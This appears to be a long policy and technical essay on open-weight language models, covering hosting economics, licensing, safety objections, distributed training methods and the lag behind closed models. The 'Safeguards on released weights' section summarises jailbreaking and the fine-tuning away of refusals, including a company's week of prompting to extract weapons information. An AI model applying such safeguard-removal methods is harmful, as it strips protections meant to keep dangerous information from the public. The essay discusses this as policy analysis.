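Kimi K3, the open-weight model that helped to prompt the July 2026 letter, shows how much hardware a strong open model needs. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot stores most of them in 4 bits, or half a byte, each:

2.8 × 10¹² parameters × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1,400 gigabytes.

Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need at least 18 of them. The actual file is larger, partly because the 4-bit format also stores scaling factors. The cloud company Hyperstack measured it at 1,561 gigabytes, which raises the minimum to 20 chips. The machines also need spare memory for users' conversations, and Hyperstack used 32 H100s, at a total of $64 an hour. Renting them for a year would cost about $560,000.

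According to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, K3 barely fits on one machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and needs at least 16 of the older B200s, which have less memory.

Fitting the model into memory isn't enough to make it useful. *Kimi K3 from day zero*, by the small, self-funded hosting company Umans, describes how the company first ran the model on 16 B200 GPUs. The system could safely handle only two long tasks at once. When Umans tried four or eight, the conversations filled the remaining memory and the work stopped. The company eventually moved to 16 B300s, with half processing users' prompts and the other half generating the answers.

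### Why large hosts are cheaper

A chip generating an answer spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory. With only one user, it fetches the weights to produce a single token. A busy host can batch requests from many users, so that each fetch produces tokens for several of them. This lets the host get far more output from the same machine than a lone owner can.

K3's design makes a large batch especially valuable. Each of its mixture-of-experts layers has 896 groups of weights, called experts, and each token uses 16 of them, so two users' tokens will usually need mostly different experts. The machine has to process 56 tokens at once (896 divided by 16) to average one token per expert, and 560 to average ten. Few organizations other than popular hosts have that many people using a model at the same moment.

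We can estimate the difference from tests by another hosting company, Wafer, which Umans cites. On one machine with eight B300s, K3 produced 172 tokens per second for a single user and up to 1,568 in total when serving many users. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* (2026) gives a retail rental price of $3 per chip-hour, or $24 an hour for the machine. Each request in Wafer's tests had 1,024 input tokens and 400 output tokens, so the last row of the table includes the price of the input. That row assumes $3 per million input tokens, the price most hosts charged at launch, and $15 per million output tokens, Umans' price.

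| How someone uses K3 | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|
| Rents the machine and serves one user, day and night | $39 |
| Rents the machine all day but serves one user for only eight hours | $116 |
| Rents the machine and keeps it full of users | $4 |
| Buys the same work from a host | about $23 |

The estimate leaves out staff and spare machines, and no host runs at full capacity all the time. But a lone user would pay more to run K3 than to buy access to it, even if they worked nonstop.

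On any one machine, a host has to choose between speed and economy. SemiAnalysis measured 2,027 tokens per second per chip when each user received 200 tokens per second, and 7,855 when each received 30. The slower service cut the cost from 31 cents per million tokens to 8. (These figures count input as well as output, so they look much lower than those in the table.) A large host can offer both a fast service and a cheap one by running them on separate machines, but an organization with one machine has to compromise.

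Spreading a model over many people's computers would not remove this disadvantage. In Pluralis's scheme, each token passes through every block of the model in turn. If a model had seven blocks on different continents and each step over the internet took 50 milliseconds, a user would receive about three tokens per second. The network could serve many users at once, but each would wait much longer than a customer of an ordinary host.

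### Who hosts open models

No single host dominates the market so far, though economies of scale could still produce a dominant one. On the day Moonshot released K3's weights, Willison (2026) counted seven providers offering the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) estimates that four months later the largest host, DeepSeek, had 16.7% of OpenRouter's traffic across all models. Tencent had 12.5%, followed by the independent hosts DeepInfra with 7.8% and Wafer with 5.3%.

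OpenAI handled 4.9% of the tokens but received 26.4% of the estimated revenue, and another 17% went to Anthropic's own service. These shares can change quickly, since Tencent had lost 34 percentage points in a week. OpenRouter's customers have also chosen a service that makes switching easy, so its traffic is weak evidence about large companies with long contracts or people who run models themselves.

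Umans is good evidence that new hosts can enter. Some providers had an agreement with Moonshot and received K3 early. Baseten confirms that it had the weights before the release. Umans had no agreement and no advance notice, but it downloaded the public file and was serving the model the same day, which nobody could do with Claude. However, Umans rented at least some of its machines from Amazon, so a customer who chose this small company over a large cloud provider might still have been using Amazon's data centres.

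K3's licence also limits who may host it. A company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot to use K3 commercially if it and its affiliates together have more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low" and says almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Small hosts can therefore offer K3 without Moonshot's consent, but most large ones need it, as they would need the developer's consent for a closed model.

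The host can add restrictions too. Databricks forbids customers from using Kimi models on its platform, or the models' output, to build competing AI systems. People who run the weights themselves don't have to accept Databricks' terms, but they need the hardware.

Moonshot appears to be using the licence to earn money from the companies that own the data centres. It was seeking up to 30% of the revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from K3, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*. The article describes the big clouds as the main route to business customers and cites analysts who expect few of those customers to run K3 themselves. This is close to what Widder, Whittaker and West predicted, since the release gives Moonshot a way into the American market and the same cloud companies earn money whether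 customers choose an open model or a closed one. Google also has its own frontier lab, and Microsoft and Amazon have each invested in at least one.

But a customer who can move from Claude to K3 gains bargaining power over Anthropic even if both models run in the same Amazon data center. The infrastructure objection is therefore stronger against the claim that open weights spread power over AI in general than against the narrower claim that they limit what a frontier lab can do to its customers.

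Smaller models are also much easier to run independently. QwQ-32B, the model that Prime Intellect's network post-trained, has about 32 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. Batching matters less to someone who already owns the card and would otherwise leave it idle. GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face ran on its own machines during its investigation in July, falls between these extremes. Umans puts K3 at nearly four times the size of GLM-5.2, so at 4 bits GLM-5.2 would fit on a single machine with eight H100s. A company with a modest budget can therefore run an open model that no lab or host can take away, but not one of the largest.

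### Safeguards on released weights

The safety objection is that a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train it to stop refusing. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, says that every open-weight model has a version without its refusals. A search for such versions on Hugging Face finds more than 8,000 models.

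Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which ordinary fine-tuning damaged a model's safety training and standard tests did not detect the damage. Legal terms offer little protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

A closed lab can watch for misuse. Anthropic found accounts using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, then banned and reported them. Moonshot can't do this for copies of K3 on other people's machines, and it can't fix flaws in those copies either. Mindgard spent a week getting past an earlier Kimi model's safeguards with prompts alone and obtained dangerous information about several kinds of weapons. Closed models have similar weaknesses, as Amazon's researchers found with Fable 5, but Anthropic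 added a new classifier for every Fable 5 user. Moonshot could publish a corrected version of its model, but nobody would have to use it.

This evidence shows convincingly that users can remove safeguards, but it is much weaker on how much harm they have done as a result. Özcan and colleagues acknowledged in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models. They warned against taking comfort from this, because models are improving quickly and no one systematically tracks misuse.

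Distributed training doesn't avoid the problem. Anyone can download Covenant-72B and remove its safeguards, and a model split among Pluralis's participants would have Long's "No-Off Problem" instead.

### Amodei's position

Dario Amodei's post of July 27, 2026, is the best-known version of the safety objection from a frontier lab. In it, he opposed a ban on American companies using open models, arguing that it would protect American labs from competition but do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks.

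His main worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. He wrote that this risk doesn't depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, and that the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret. His second worry is misuse by others, for which he considers open models potentially riskier than closed ones, whichever country they come from.

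Instead of a ban, Anthropic supports three policies:

- stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling;
- deter large-scale distillation of American models;
- require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Amodei would exempt less capable models, including those from startups and universities. He also accepts that testing would have to be global to work, so China would need to take part.

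None of these policies bans open weights, but together they could greatly reduce the supply of strong open models. The first two would slow the Chinese companies that now publish many of the best ones. The third would apply the same tests to open and closed models, but a failure would be harder to fix in an open model. The developer of a closed model could add a filter or limit access to approved customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Users can remove a filter from an open model, so its developer would have to remove the dangerous capability from the model itself or not publish the weights.

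Much therefore depends on whether developers can make safeguards that still work once other people have the model. Amodei mentions promising research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training a model in separate modules. Other researchers are trying to make models forget dangerous knowledge or resist tampering. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that critics find these methods either weaken useful abilities or don't withstand determined attempts to get around them, but argues that it is too early to dismiss them. If none of the methods works, mandatory testing would amount to a ban on open models above a certain level of capability.

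Anthropic has a commercial interest in such rules. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), the investor David Sacks accuses the company of using fear to obtain regulations that only it could easily meet. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, finds the cybersecurity concerns credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers. Amodei's exemption for less capable models answers part of this criticism, but it wouldn't help a company like Moonshot, whose models are capable enough to compete with Anthropic's.

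### Comparing the risks

Supporters of open weights answer that critics should ask how much danger a release adds. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues call this marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They measure it against what an attacker could already do with closed models or older tools such as web search, and they account for existing defences. For example, a model that explains how to write a convincing scam email adds little risk if criminals already write such emails and filters stop most of them. Kapoor and colleagues found that most research on misuse had not made this comparison well enough to show how much risk open models added.

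OpenAI reasoned in a similar way before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025. It trained a version of the model to perform malicious tasks, tested that version, and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Anthropic also defended Fable 5 by comparison, showing that Kimi K2.7 could find the same software vulnerabilities.

The weakness of OpenAI's test, which Özcan and colleagues call "a moving target", is that every release changes the standard for the next one. Suppose each new model makes an attacker 10% more effective than the models already available do, and each developer considers that acceptable. After ten releases, the attacker is 2.6 times as effective. Regulators could avoid this by measuring every model against a fixed point, such as what a person could do without AI. But a country that blocked a release on those grounds would gain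 little if a developer elsewhere published an equivalent model.

Open models also help defenders, as they helped Hugging Face. Whether defenders gain more than attackers probably depends on the kind of attack. A company that uses a model to find a flaw in its software can often repair it within days. But Amodei gives the example of a virus capable of causing a pandemic, which an attacker might make quickly but which would take years to defend against. The same release could therefore improve security against hackers and make biological attacks more likely. The Centre for Future Generations points out that the specialized data needed to adapt a model for the most dangerous purposes is often harder to obtain than the model, so governments could control the data instead of the model.

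The remaining reply is that keeping powerful models in a few hands is dangerous. Closed weights let a lab monitor its customers, but outsiders have no comparable way to monitor the lab. Closed weights also didn't prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running the models itself. OpenAI could shut its models down, though, and nobody could shut down every copy of an open model. That ability will matter a great deal to someone who fears misuse by thousands of unknown people, but someone who mainly fears the labs, or a government acting through them, will worry about who controls it.

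### No check, or too costly a check

The infrastructure and safety objections partly conflict, because if hardly anyone can run the best open models, hardly anyone can misuse them either. But the cost of hardware can make lasting independence expensive without stopping a well-funded attacker. At Hyperstack's price, 32 chips cost about $11,000 for a week, and a criminal group might need no more than that. A hospital that never wants to depend on a lab or a host would have to pay for the machines year after year.

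The objections also call for different policies. If open weights don't check the labs because a few companies own the computing power, publishing more models won't help much, and governments would do better to fund public clusters or make it easier for new hosts to compete. If open weights do check the labs but create too much risk, governments have to decide which models are too dangerous to publish. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers, with stricter conditions for more capable models. Under such a system, most existing open models could stay available for people to inspect and modify. But if the limit on open models stayed fixed while closed models improved, the labs' customers would have less and less reason to believe they could switch to open ones.

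## How training over the internet works and what it has produced

The case for distributed training assumes that people can train a large model together over the internet. Standard methods make this impractical because every machine has to exchange updates with the others at every step. Researchers have found ways to exchange far less, and several groups have used these methods to train models with billions of parameters.

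### Why the standard method is too slow

The simplest way to divide a training run is data parallelism. Every participant, or node, holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of each batch. The node computes a gradient from its part, which is a list with one number per weight that indicates how the weight should change. The nodes then average their gradients and all make the same change, so their copies stay identical.

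Epoch AI calculated how long this would take for a model of DeepSeek-V3's size over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second. Each node has to pass on two numbers per parameter, one on the way to the average and one on the way back, at 32 bits each:

2 × (671 × 10⁹) × 32 bits ≈ 4.3 × 10¹³ bits per update

4.3 × 10¹³ bits ÷ (6 × 10⁷ bits per second) ≈ 8 days per update

8 days × 235,000 updates ≈ 5,000 years

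DeepSeek's own cluster finished training in about 54 days, making one update every 20 seconds. Over the home connection, nodes could complete an exchange within ten minutes only if the model had no more than about 600 million parameters.

### Exchanging updates less often

DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, lets each node train alone for a while before it contacts the others. All nodes start a round with the same weights, θ. Each node r then takes H ordinary training steps on its own data, called inner steps, and arrives at its own weights, θᵣ. The nodes average their accumulated changes, and an outer optimizer applies the result to the shared model. The two update rules are:

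inner, repeated H times: θᵣ ← θᵣ − (the optimizer's step on node r's own batch)

outer, once per round: θ ← θ − α × average of (θ − θᵣ) over all nodes

Here α sets the fraction of the average change applied to the shared model. Suppose a weight starts at 10, and one node moves it to 9.4 and another to 9.0. The decreases are 0.6 and 1.0, which average 0.8. If α is 1, the new shared weight is 9.2, the average of the two nodes' weights. If α is 0.65, it is 9.48. Lidin and colleagues used this outer rule for Covenant-72B. They kept α at 1 for most of the run and lowered it to 0.65 when progress stalled near the end. DiLoCo's original outer optimizer also carries over part of the change from earlier rounds.

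According to Epoch AI, Douillard and colleagues could take up to 500 inner steps per round with only a small loss in performance. With 500 times fewer exchanges, the 5,000 years become about ten, which is still far too slow.

### Sending less each time

Nodes can also send less data. Quantization stores each number less precisely. Using 8 bits instead of 32 cuts the data to a quarter, and using 4 bits cuts it to an eighth, which would reduce the ten years to about fifteen months. Sparsification goes further by sending only some of the numbers, usually the largest.

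Covenant-72B's method, SparseLoCo, combines both with DiLoCo's long rounds. It divides the model's weight matrices into blocks of 64 by 64, or 4,096 weights, and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position in the block, since 2¹² is 4,096. A block therefore takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits, a 146-fold reduction from the 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits needed to send every change at 32 bits. A more compact code could cut each position from 12 bits to about 7.4, but Lidin and colleagues found that it added too much overhead.

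Discarding 63 of every 64 changes would harm the model if the node simply forgot them. Instead, each node keeps the unsent part in a memory, eᵣ, and adds it to the next round's changes. This is called error feedback:

message = compress(βeᵣ + θ − θᵣ)

new eᵣ = βeᵣ + θ − θᵣ − message

The factor β, which is 0.95 in Covenant-72B, makes old unsent changes fade slowly, so small changes that persist can add up until they are large enough to send. Suppose training changes a weight by 0.3 in every round, but the node sends only changes above 0.8. After the first round, the node stores 0.3. In the second, the total is 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.585, which is still too small. In the third, it reaches about 0.86, and the node sends it.

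For a model with 72.7 billion parameters, the compressed update is about 2 gigabytes instead of 291. When nodes average full gradients, they can combine them as they pass them along, so the result stays the same size no matter how many nodes contribute. But Covenant-72B's participants downloaded each selected participant's update separately. With 20 participants, each downloaded up to 38 gigabytes per round. With 200, it would be about 400 gigabytes, so the method would need changes before thousands of people could take part.

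The reported connection speeds are also hard to reconcile with these sizes. Lidin and colleagues report that communication took an average of 70 seconds per round and that no node exceeded 500 megabits per second for downloads or 110 for uploads. At those speeds, uploading 2 gigabytes would take about 145 seconds, and downloading 16 other updates would take more than eight minutes. Speeds eight times higher would roughly fit, which suggests that they may have written megabits where they meant megabytes. In that case, the participants had connections of several gigabits per second, which are normal in a data centre but rare in a home.

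### Communicating while the chips work

In basic DiLoCo, the chips wait while the nodes exchange updates. Streaming DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues published in 2025, divides the weights into groups and synchronizes one group at a time while training continues. According to Epoch AI, this method and 4-bit quantization together reduce the bandwidth needed about 100-fold compared with ordinary data parallelism.

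Epoch AI also estimated how much larger training runs could get with these techniques. INTELLECT-1 used only long rounds and 8-bit quantization. Halving the precision to 4 bits and sending a quarter of the changes would cut the traffic by a factor of eight, so the same connections could support a model eight times larger. Developers usually increase training data in proportion to model size, so that model would take 64 times the compute, or about 3.8e24 FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 used. Overlapping communication with computation might allow another factor of four.

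This estimate covers only connections. Nobody has tested all the techniques together at that size, and each node would still have to hold the whole model.

### Splitting the model between nodes

During training, a node needs memory for the gradients and the optimizer's state as well as the weights, so each Covenant-72B participant needed at least eight data-centre chips. Pluralis avoids this requirement by giving each node only one block of the model, but the nodes then have to pass outputs forward and gradients back constantly.

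These outputs, called activations, are large. In Pluralis-8B, each token has 5,120 activation values, so a text of 4,096 tokens produces

4,096 × 5,120 × 32 bits ≈ 671 million bits

at every boundary between blocks. A connection of 200 megabits per second would take over three seconds to send them. Snewin, in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, makes a similar calculation for an earlier model of 7.5 billion parameters, whose activations would take about five seconds to cross one boundary at 100 megabits per second. One forward pass would then take about three minutes, and training needs hundreds of thousands of passes.

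In a transformer, the usual kind of language model, each layer adds its output to a running total that passes through the whole model. Pluralis's solution is to design the layers so that everything they add lies in the same small subspace, with about 51 dimensions instead of 5,120. Similarly, a point on a sheet of paper in a three-dimensional room needs only two coordinates if everyone knows where the sheet is. A node can therefore send 51 numbers per token, and the next node can recover all 5,120.

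Avraham and colleagues write each layer's output weights as W = ZUᵀ, where U has 5,120 rows and about 51 columns and is the same for every layer. Before sending the running total X, the node subtracts a part that depends only on the input text, which the receiver can also compute. The node multiplies the rest by U, and the receiver multiplies by Uᵀ to recover it. No information is lost, and the text now takes about 0.03 seconds to cross a boundary.

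The restriction reduces what the layers can learn. The model has 8.6 billion trainable parameters, compared with about 12 billion for the same design without compression. Snewin writes that such models perform about as well as standard ones at the 8-billion scale, but the claim comes from the company that invented the method.

Several nodes hold copies of each block, and the copies have to stay similar. Every 20 steps, the nodes average 5% of the block's weights, so each weight is averaged once every 400 steps. The nodes keep training while they wait for the average, so their weights have changed by the time it arrives. Each node therefore adds the difference between the average and the value it sent to its current weight. If a node sent 10, the average was 9.8 and its weight has since moved to 9.5, the new weight is 9.5 + (9.8 − 10) = 9.3.

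This design should work better for larger models. Doubling a model's width doubles the data that crosses each boundary but quadruples the computation in each block, so the nodes have more time to send the data. But a larger model may also need more blocks, and Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that each extra block adds a delay.

### The loss of efficiency

Distributed runs lose some computing time because the chips wait for the network. In each Covenant-72B round, the nodes computed for 20 minutes and communicated for 70 seconds, so the chips worked about 94.5% of the time. For INTELLECT-1, the figures were 38 minutes and 8.3 minutes, or about 82%.

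Distributed training also makes the model learn less from the same amount of computation. The copies of the model on separate nodes diverge as they train, and averaging their weights doesn't fully correct for this. Epoch AI, citing work on DiLoCo by Charles and colleagues (2025), estimates that going from one node to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. A run on eight nodes would therefore need about 1.5 times as much compute as a run on one to produce an equally good model.

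Epoch AI extends this to 10,000 nodes by assuming that every eightfold increase in nodes multiplies the compute needed by another 1.5. Since 10,000 is about 8^4.4, the penalty is 1.5^4.4, or about 6. Matching DeepSeek-V3 would then take about 2e25 FLOP instead of 3.3e24. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation, and it goes far beyond the experiments. The penalty depends on the number of nodes rather than the number of chips, so by the same formula a network of twenty small data centres would need about 1.8 times the compute, much less than a network of 10,000 gaming computers with the same total power.

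### INTELLECT-1 and Consilience 40B

Three of the main distributed runs can be compared on the same tests, which Lidin and colleagues ran on all the models below. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a text, and MMLU consists of exam questions from many subjects. Compute is estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens.

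| Model | Where it was trained | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6e22 | 44.8 | 70.3 | 32.7 |
| Consilience 40B | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9e23 | 31.1 | 63.7 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8e23 | 56.8 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | Data centre | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4e22 | 45.1 | 76.2 | 41.7 |
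| K2 | Data centre | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5e23 | 53.8 | 82.9 | 65.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | Data centre | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4e23 | 57.4 | 84.3 | 65.6 |

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 with DiLoCo in late 2024. Each node took 100 training steps between exchanges and sent its updates in 8-bit form. At most 14 nodes took part at once, each with eight H100 chips. Llama 2 7B beat INTELLECT-1 on all seven tests in the full comparison. Meta had released that model in July 2023 and used about 40% more compute to train it. Among models of INTELLECT-1's own time, Epoch AI rates it about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller Alibaba model trained with a similar amount of compute.

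Consilience 40B is the first large model trained on Nous Research's Psyche network. The nodes communicate after every step, using a method called DeMo to send only the most important parts of each update and save the rest for later. The run used nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, yet the model scored lower on every test. Its MMLU score of 24.2 is no better than guessing, which would average 25 on four-option questions.

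These scores show that a network can gather a lot of compute and still produce a weak model, but they don't show that DeMo fails. Lidin and colleagues, who work mostly for a competing company, tested a checkpoint from an effort that was still under way, and had to use different software for it. Nous also trained the model partly on code and multilingual text, which may not raise its scores on English-language tests.

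### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B is much stronger. On average, about 17 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 contributed at some point. The model beat K2 on three of the seven tests, including MMLU, and lost on the other four.

For the last 14 billion tokens of training, a little over 1% of the total, Lidin and colleagues switched from ordinary web text to higher-quality data, over a quarter of which was instructions. This raised the model's MMLU score from 62.5 to 67.1. Before the switch, the model scored below both K2 and Llama 2 70B on that test. Using better data late in training is legitimate and common, but it makes the comparison less informative about the network because it could hide a loss of efficiency from the distributed method. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled.

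Covenant also fine-tuned its model for conversation, outside the network, and compared it with K2's chat version. Covenant's model followed instructions better (64.7 against 45.5 on the IFEval test) but did worse on school mathematics problems (63.9 against 79.0 on GSM8K).

Neither data-centre model in these comparisons was a frontier model when the Covenant paper came out in 2026. Llama 2 was more than two years old, and the K2 paper had appeared in January 2025. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how a distributed run would compare with the best current methods.

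### How fast the Covenant network was

Before the run ended, Epoch AI reported that Covenant AI's training network, Templar, was achieving an effective 9e17 FLOP per second. That would make it about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre, which Epoch AI puts at 3e20. The length of the run suggests that Templar was much slower than Epoch AI reported.

The training took 6,190 rounds of 20 minutes plus 70 seconds each, or about 91 days without interruptions. Performing 4.8e23 FLOP in that time requires an average of 6e16 FLOP per second. At Epoch AI's figure for its speed, the network would have finished in about six days.

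The lower number also fits the hardware better. With 17 contributing participants and eight chips each, it works out to about 4.5e14 FLOP per second per chip, somewhat more than DeepSeek got from its older H800s. Epoch AI's figure would require nearly 7e15 per chip. That figure may be the theoretical maximum of every chip connected to the network, including those of participants whose updates weren't selected. About 24 participants were active at any time, with roughly 195 chips in total. Epoch AI's 9e17 divided among those chips is 4.6e15 each, which is close to the B200's limit for 8-bit arithmetic.

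If the estimate based on the length of the run is right, the network was about 5,000 times slower than a frontier data centre. A network of the same size would then take much longer to train a larger model than Epoch AI's figure suggests, though the amount of compute that went into Covenant-72B doesn't change.

### Pluralis-8B

Pluralis trained its 8.6-billion-parameter model from May 14 to June 23, 2026, on 500 billion tokens of educational web text. Avraham and colleagues measured 3.1e22 FLOP over the 40 days, about half as much as INTELLECT-1 and a hundredth of DeepSeek-V3. The run is interesting mainly because its machines included gaming graphics cards that could not have held a full copy of a much larger model, and because machines kept joining and leaving, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures.

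An earlier Pluralis run, on the 7.5-billion-parameter model, drew in more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards, but their connections were unreliable. In some rounds, Snewin reports, nodes averaged their updates with only 10% of their peers. For the new run, Avraham and colleagues set nodes to shut down after failing two of any three rounds. They had found in tests on a smaller model that training slowed noticeably when fewer than about 85% of the expected nodes completed a round.

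The evaluation of Pluralis-8B compared its training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, with that of a run of the same design in an ordinary cluster. The distributed run's loss was slightly higher. This comparison is better controlled than Covenant's because both runs used the same data. However, the reference run also used the same compression, and it stopped after 27,000 steps while the distributed run continued to 60,000. The comparison therefore shows that unreliable nodes did little harm over the first 27,000 steps, but not how much the compression affected the loss.

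The network processed about 170,000 tokens per second, or 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations its chips could theoretically perform. On its public dashboard, Pluralis reports 6.74 for a standard program training a model of similar size on eight H100s in a data centre, so the distributed network was about 63% as efficient. Nodes with slower response times completed fewer batches, but bandwidth above the required minimum of 200 megabits per second made no difference.

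The run depended less on ordinary people's computers than the figure of 330 contributing nodes suggests. At most about 60 took part at a time. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of RAM, many times what a gaming computer has, so many contributors were probably using servers, even if their graphics cards were consumer models. Pluralis itself ran the first and last blocks, which accounted for 30% of the network's theoretical computing power. It also ran four machines in each of the five blocks between them. If those machines were as fast as its others, Pluralis supplied more than half of the network's total.

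More people wanted to take part, but adding machines doesn't always make a run faster. The last block was the slowest and held up the rest. Avraham and colleagues chose not to give it more machines because they expected the extra copies to drift further apart, and thought this would hurt the model more than the extra speed would help.

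## How far released weights have spread

The strongest model from a distributed run scores about as well as a Llama model from 2023. Companies that train in their own data centres and publish the weights have come much closer to the frontier, and far more people use their models. The size of the difference depends on whether one compares the models' abilities, use or training compute.

### The release of Kimi K3

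Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and promised to publish its weights on July 27. Fortune called K3 the largest open-weight language model available. It has 2.8 trillion parameters by Moonshot's count, 1.75 times as many as DeepSeek V4.

Kimi K3's weights appeared on Hugging Face on July 27. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that Moonshot published a technical report and three pieces of its training infrastructure with them. The release therefore gave outsiders some of the engineering behind the model.

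Less than two days before the release, Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page for the model, *Kimi-K3* (2026), listed only 230 people waiting for it. This is weak evidence about demand, because few people own the hardware that K3 needs, so most users reach it through a host.

Moonshot also set stricter licence terms for K3 than for Kimi K2. The only extra requirement in K2's licence, which Willison quotes, was that businesses display the model's name if their product had more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. K3's licence requires most large hosts to get Moonshot's agreement. Moonshot can't take back K2's weights or their terms, but it was free to choose new terms for K3.

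### Months behind the frontier

Epoch AI found that from January 1 to May 28, 2026, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best models overall. It compared models using its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it counted back to the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. A previous analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months.

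The estimated lag depends heavily on how "significantly" is defined. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, scored 151.6, while Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. Both scores are uncertain by several points, so the models can count as tied under a test that allows for that uncertainty. If an open model must have a higher best estimate than the closed model to count as caught up, the average lag grows to six months.

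The average gap on any given day was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. A customer choosing between the best open and closed models may therefore notice a bigger difference than "four months" suggests. The same pattern appears in another index, from the company Artificial Analysis. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after only 3.4 months. But by then Claude Fable 5 was already 9 points ahead of GLM-5.2.

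Public benchmarks probably overstate how capable open models are. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often use independent hosts to keep their questions secret, and some hosts may run the open models badly. Closed labs also don't release some of their strongest models, so Epoch AI can't include those in its index.

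*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the lag on hacking tasks at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on 70 short tasks that each tested a particular skill. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI considers the network comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

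AISI also warned that its results don't predict whether open models will match the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Joint tests of Kimi K3 by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), provide a partial answer. One test used 41 vulnerabilities from Chrome's JavaScript engine. The Decoder reports that K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

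More recent estimates are at the upper end of AISI's range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at 6–7 months on cyber tasks in October 2026, when Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open model, and at about 7 months on a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly. The lag may have grown since the spring, or open models may be weaker at these skills. Despite the lag, GLM-5.3 built working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users.

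We can place Covenant-72B roughly on the same scale because it performed about as well as Llama 2 70B in Lidin and colleagues' tests. Epoch AI gives Llama 2 70B a score of 113 and the original GPT-4, from March 2023, a score of 126. This suggests that the strongest distributed model was at least three years behind the closed frontier when the paper came out in March 2026. It was also some 35 points behind Kimi K2.5, an open model released that January. Seven tests are too few to give an exact number, but the distance is several times the gap between open and closed models.

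### Downloads and derivatives

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, the models had 2.04 billion downloads, six times the total a year earlier. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 942 million of these and Meta's Llama for 476 million. DeepSeek had reached 128 million in January.

Most of these downloads were of models much weaker than the largest open ones, which lag the frontier by a few months. About three-quarters went to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, many of which can run on a good laptop. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

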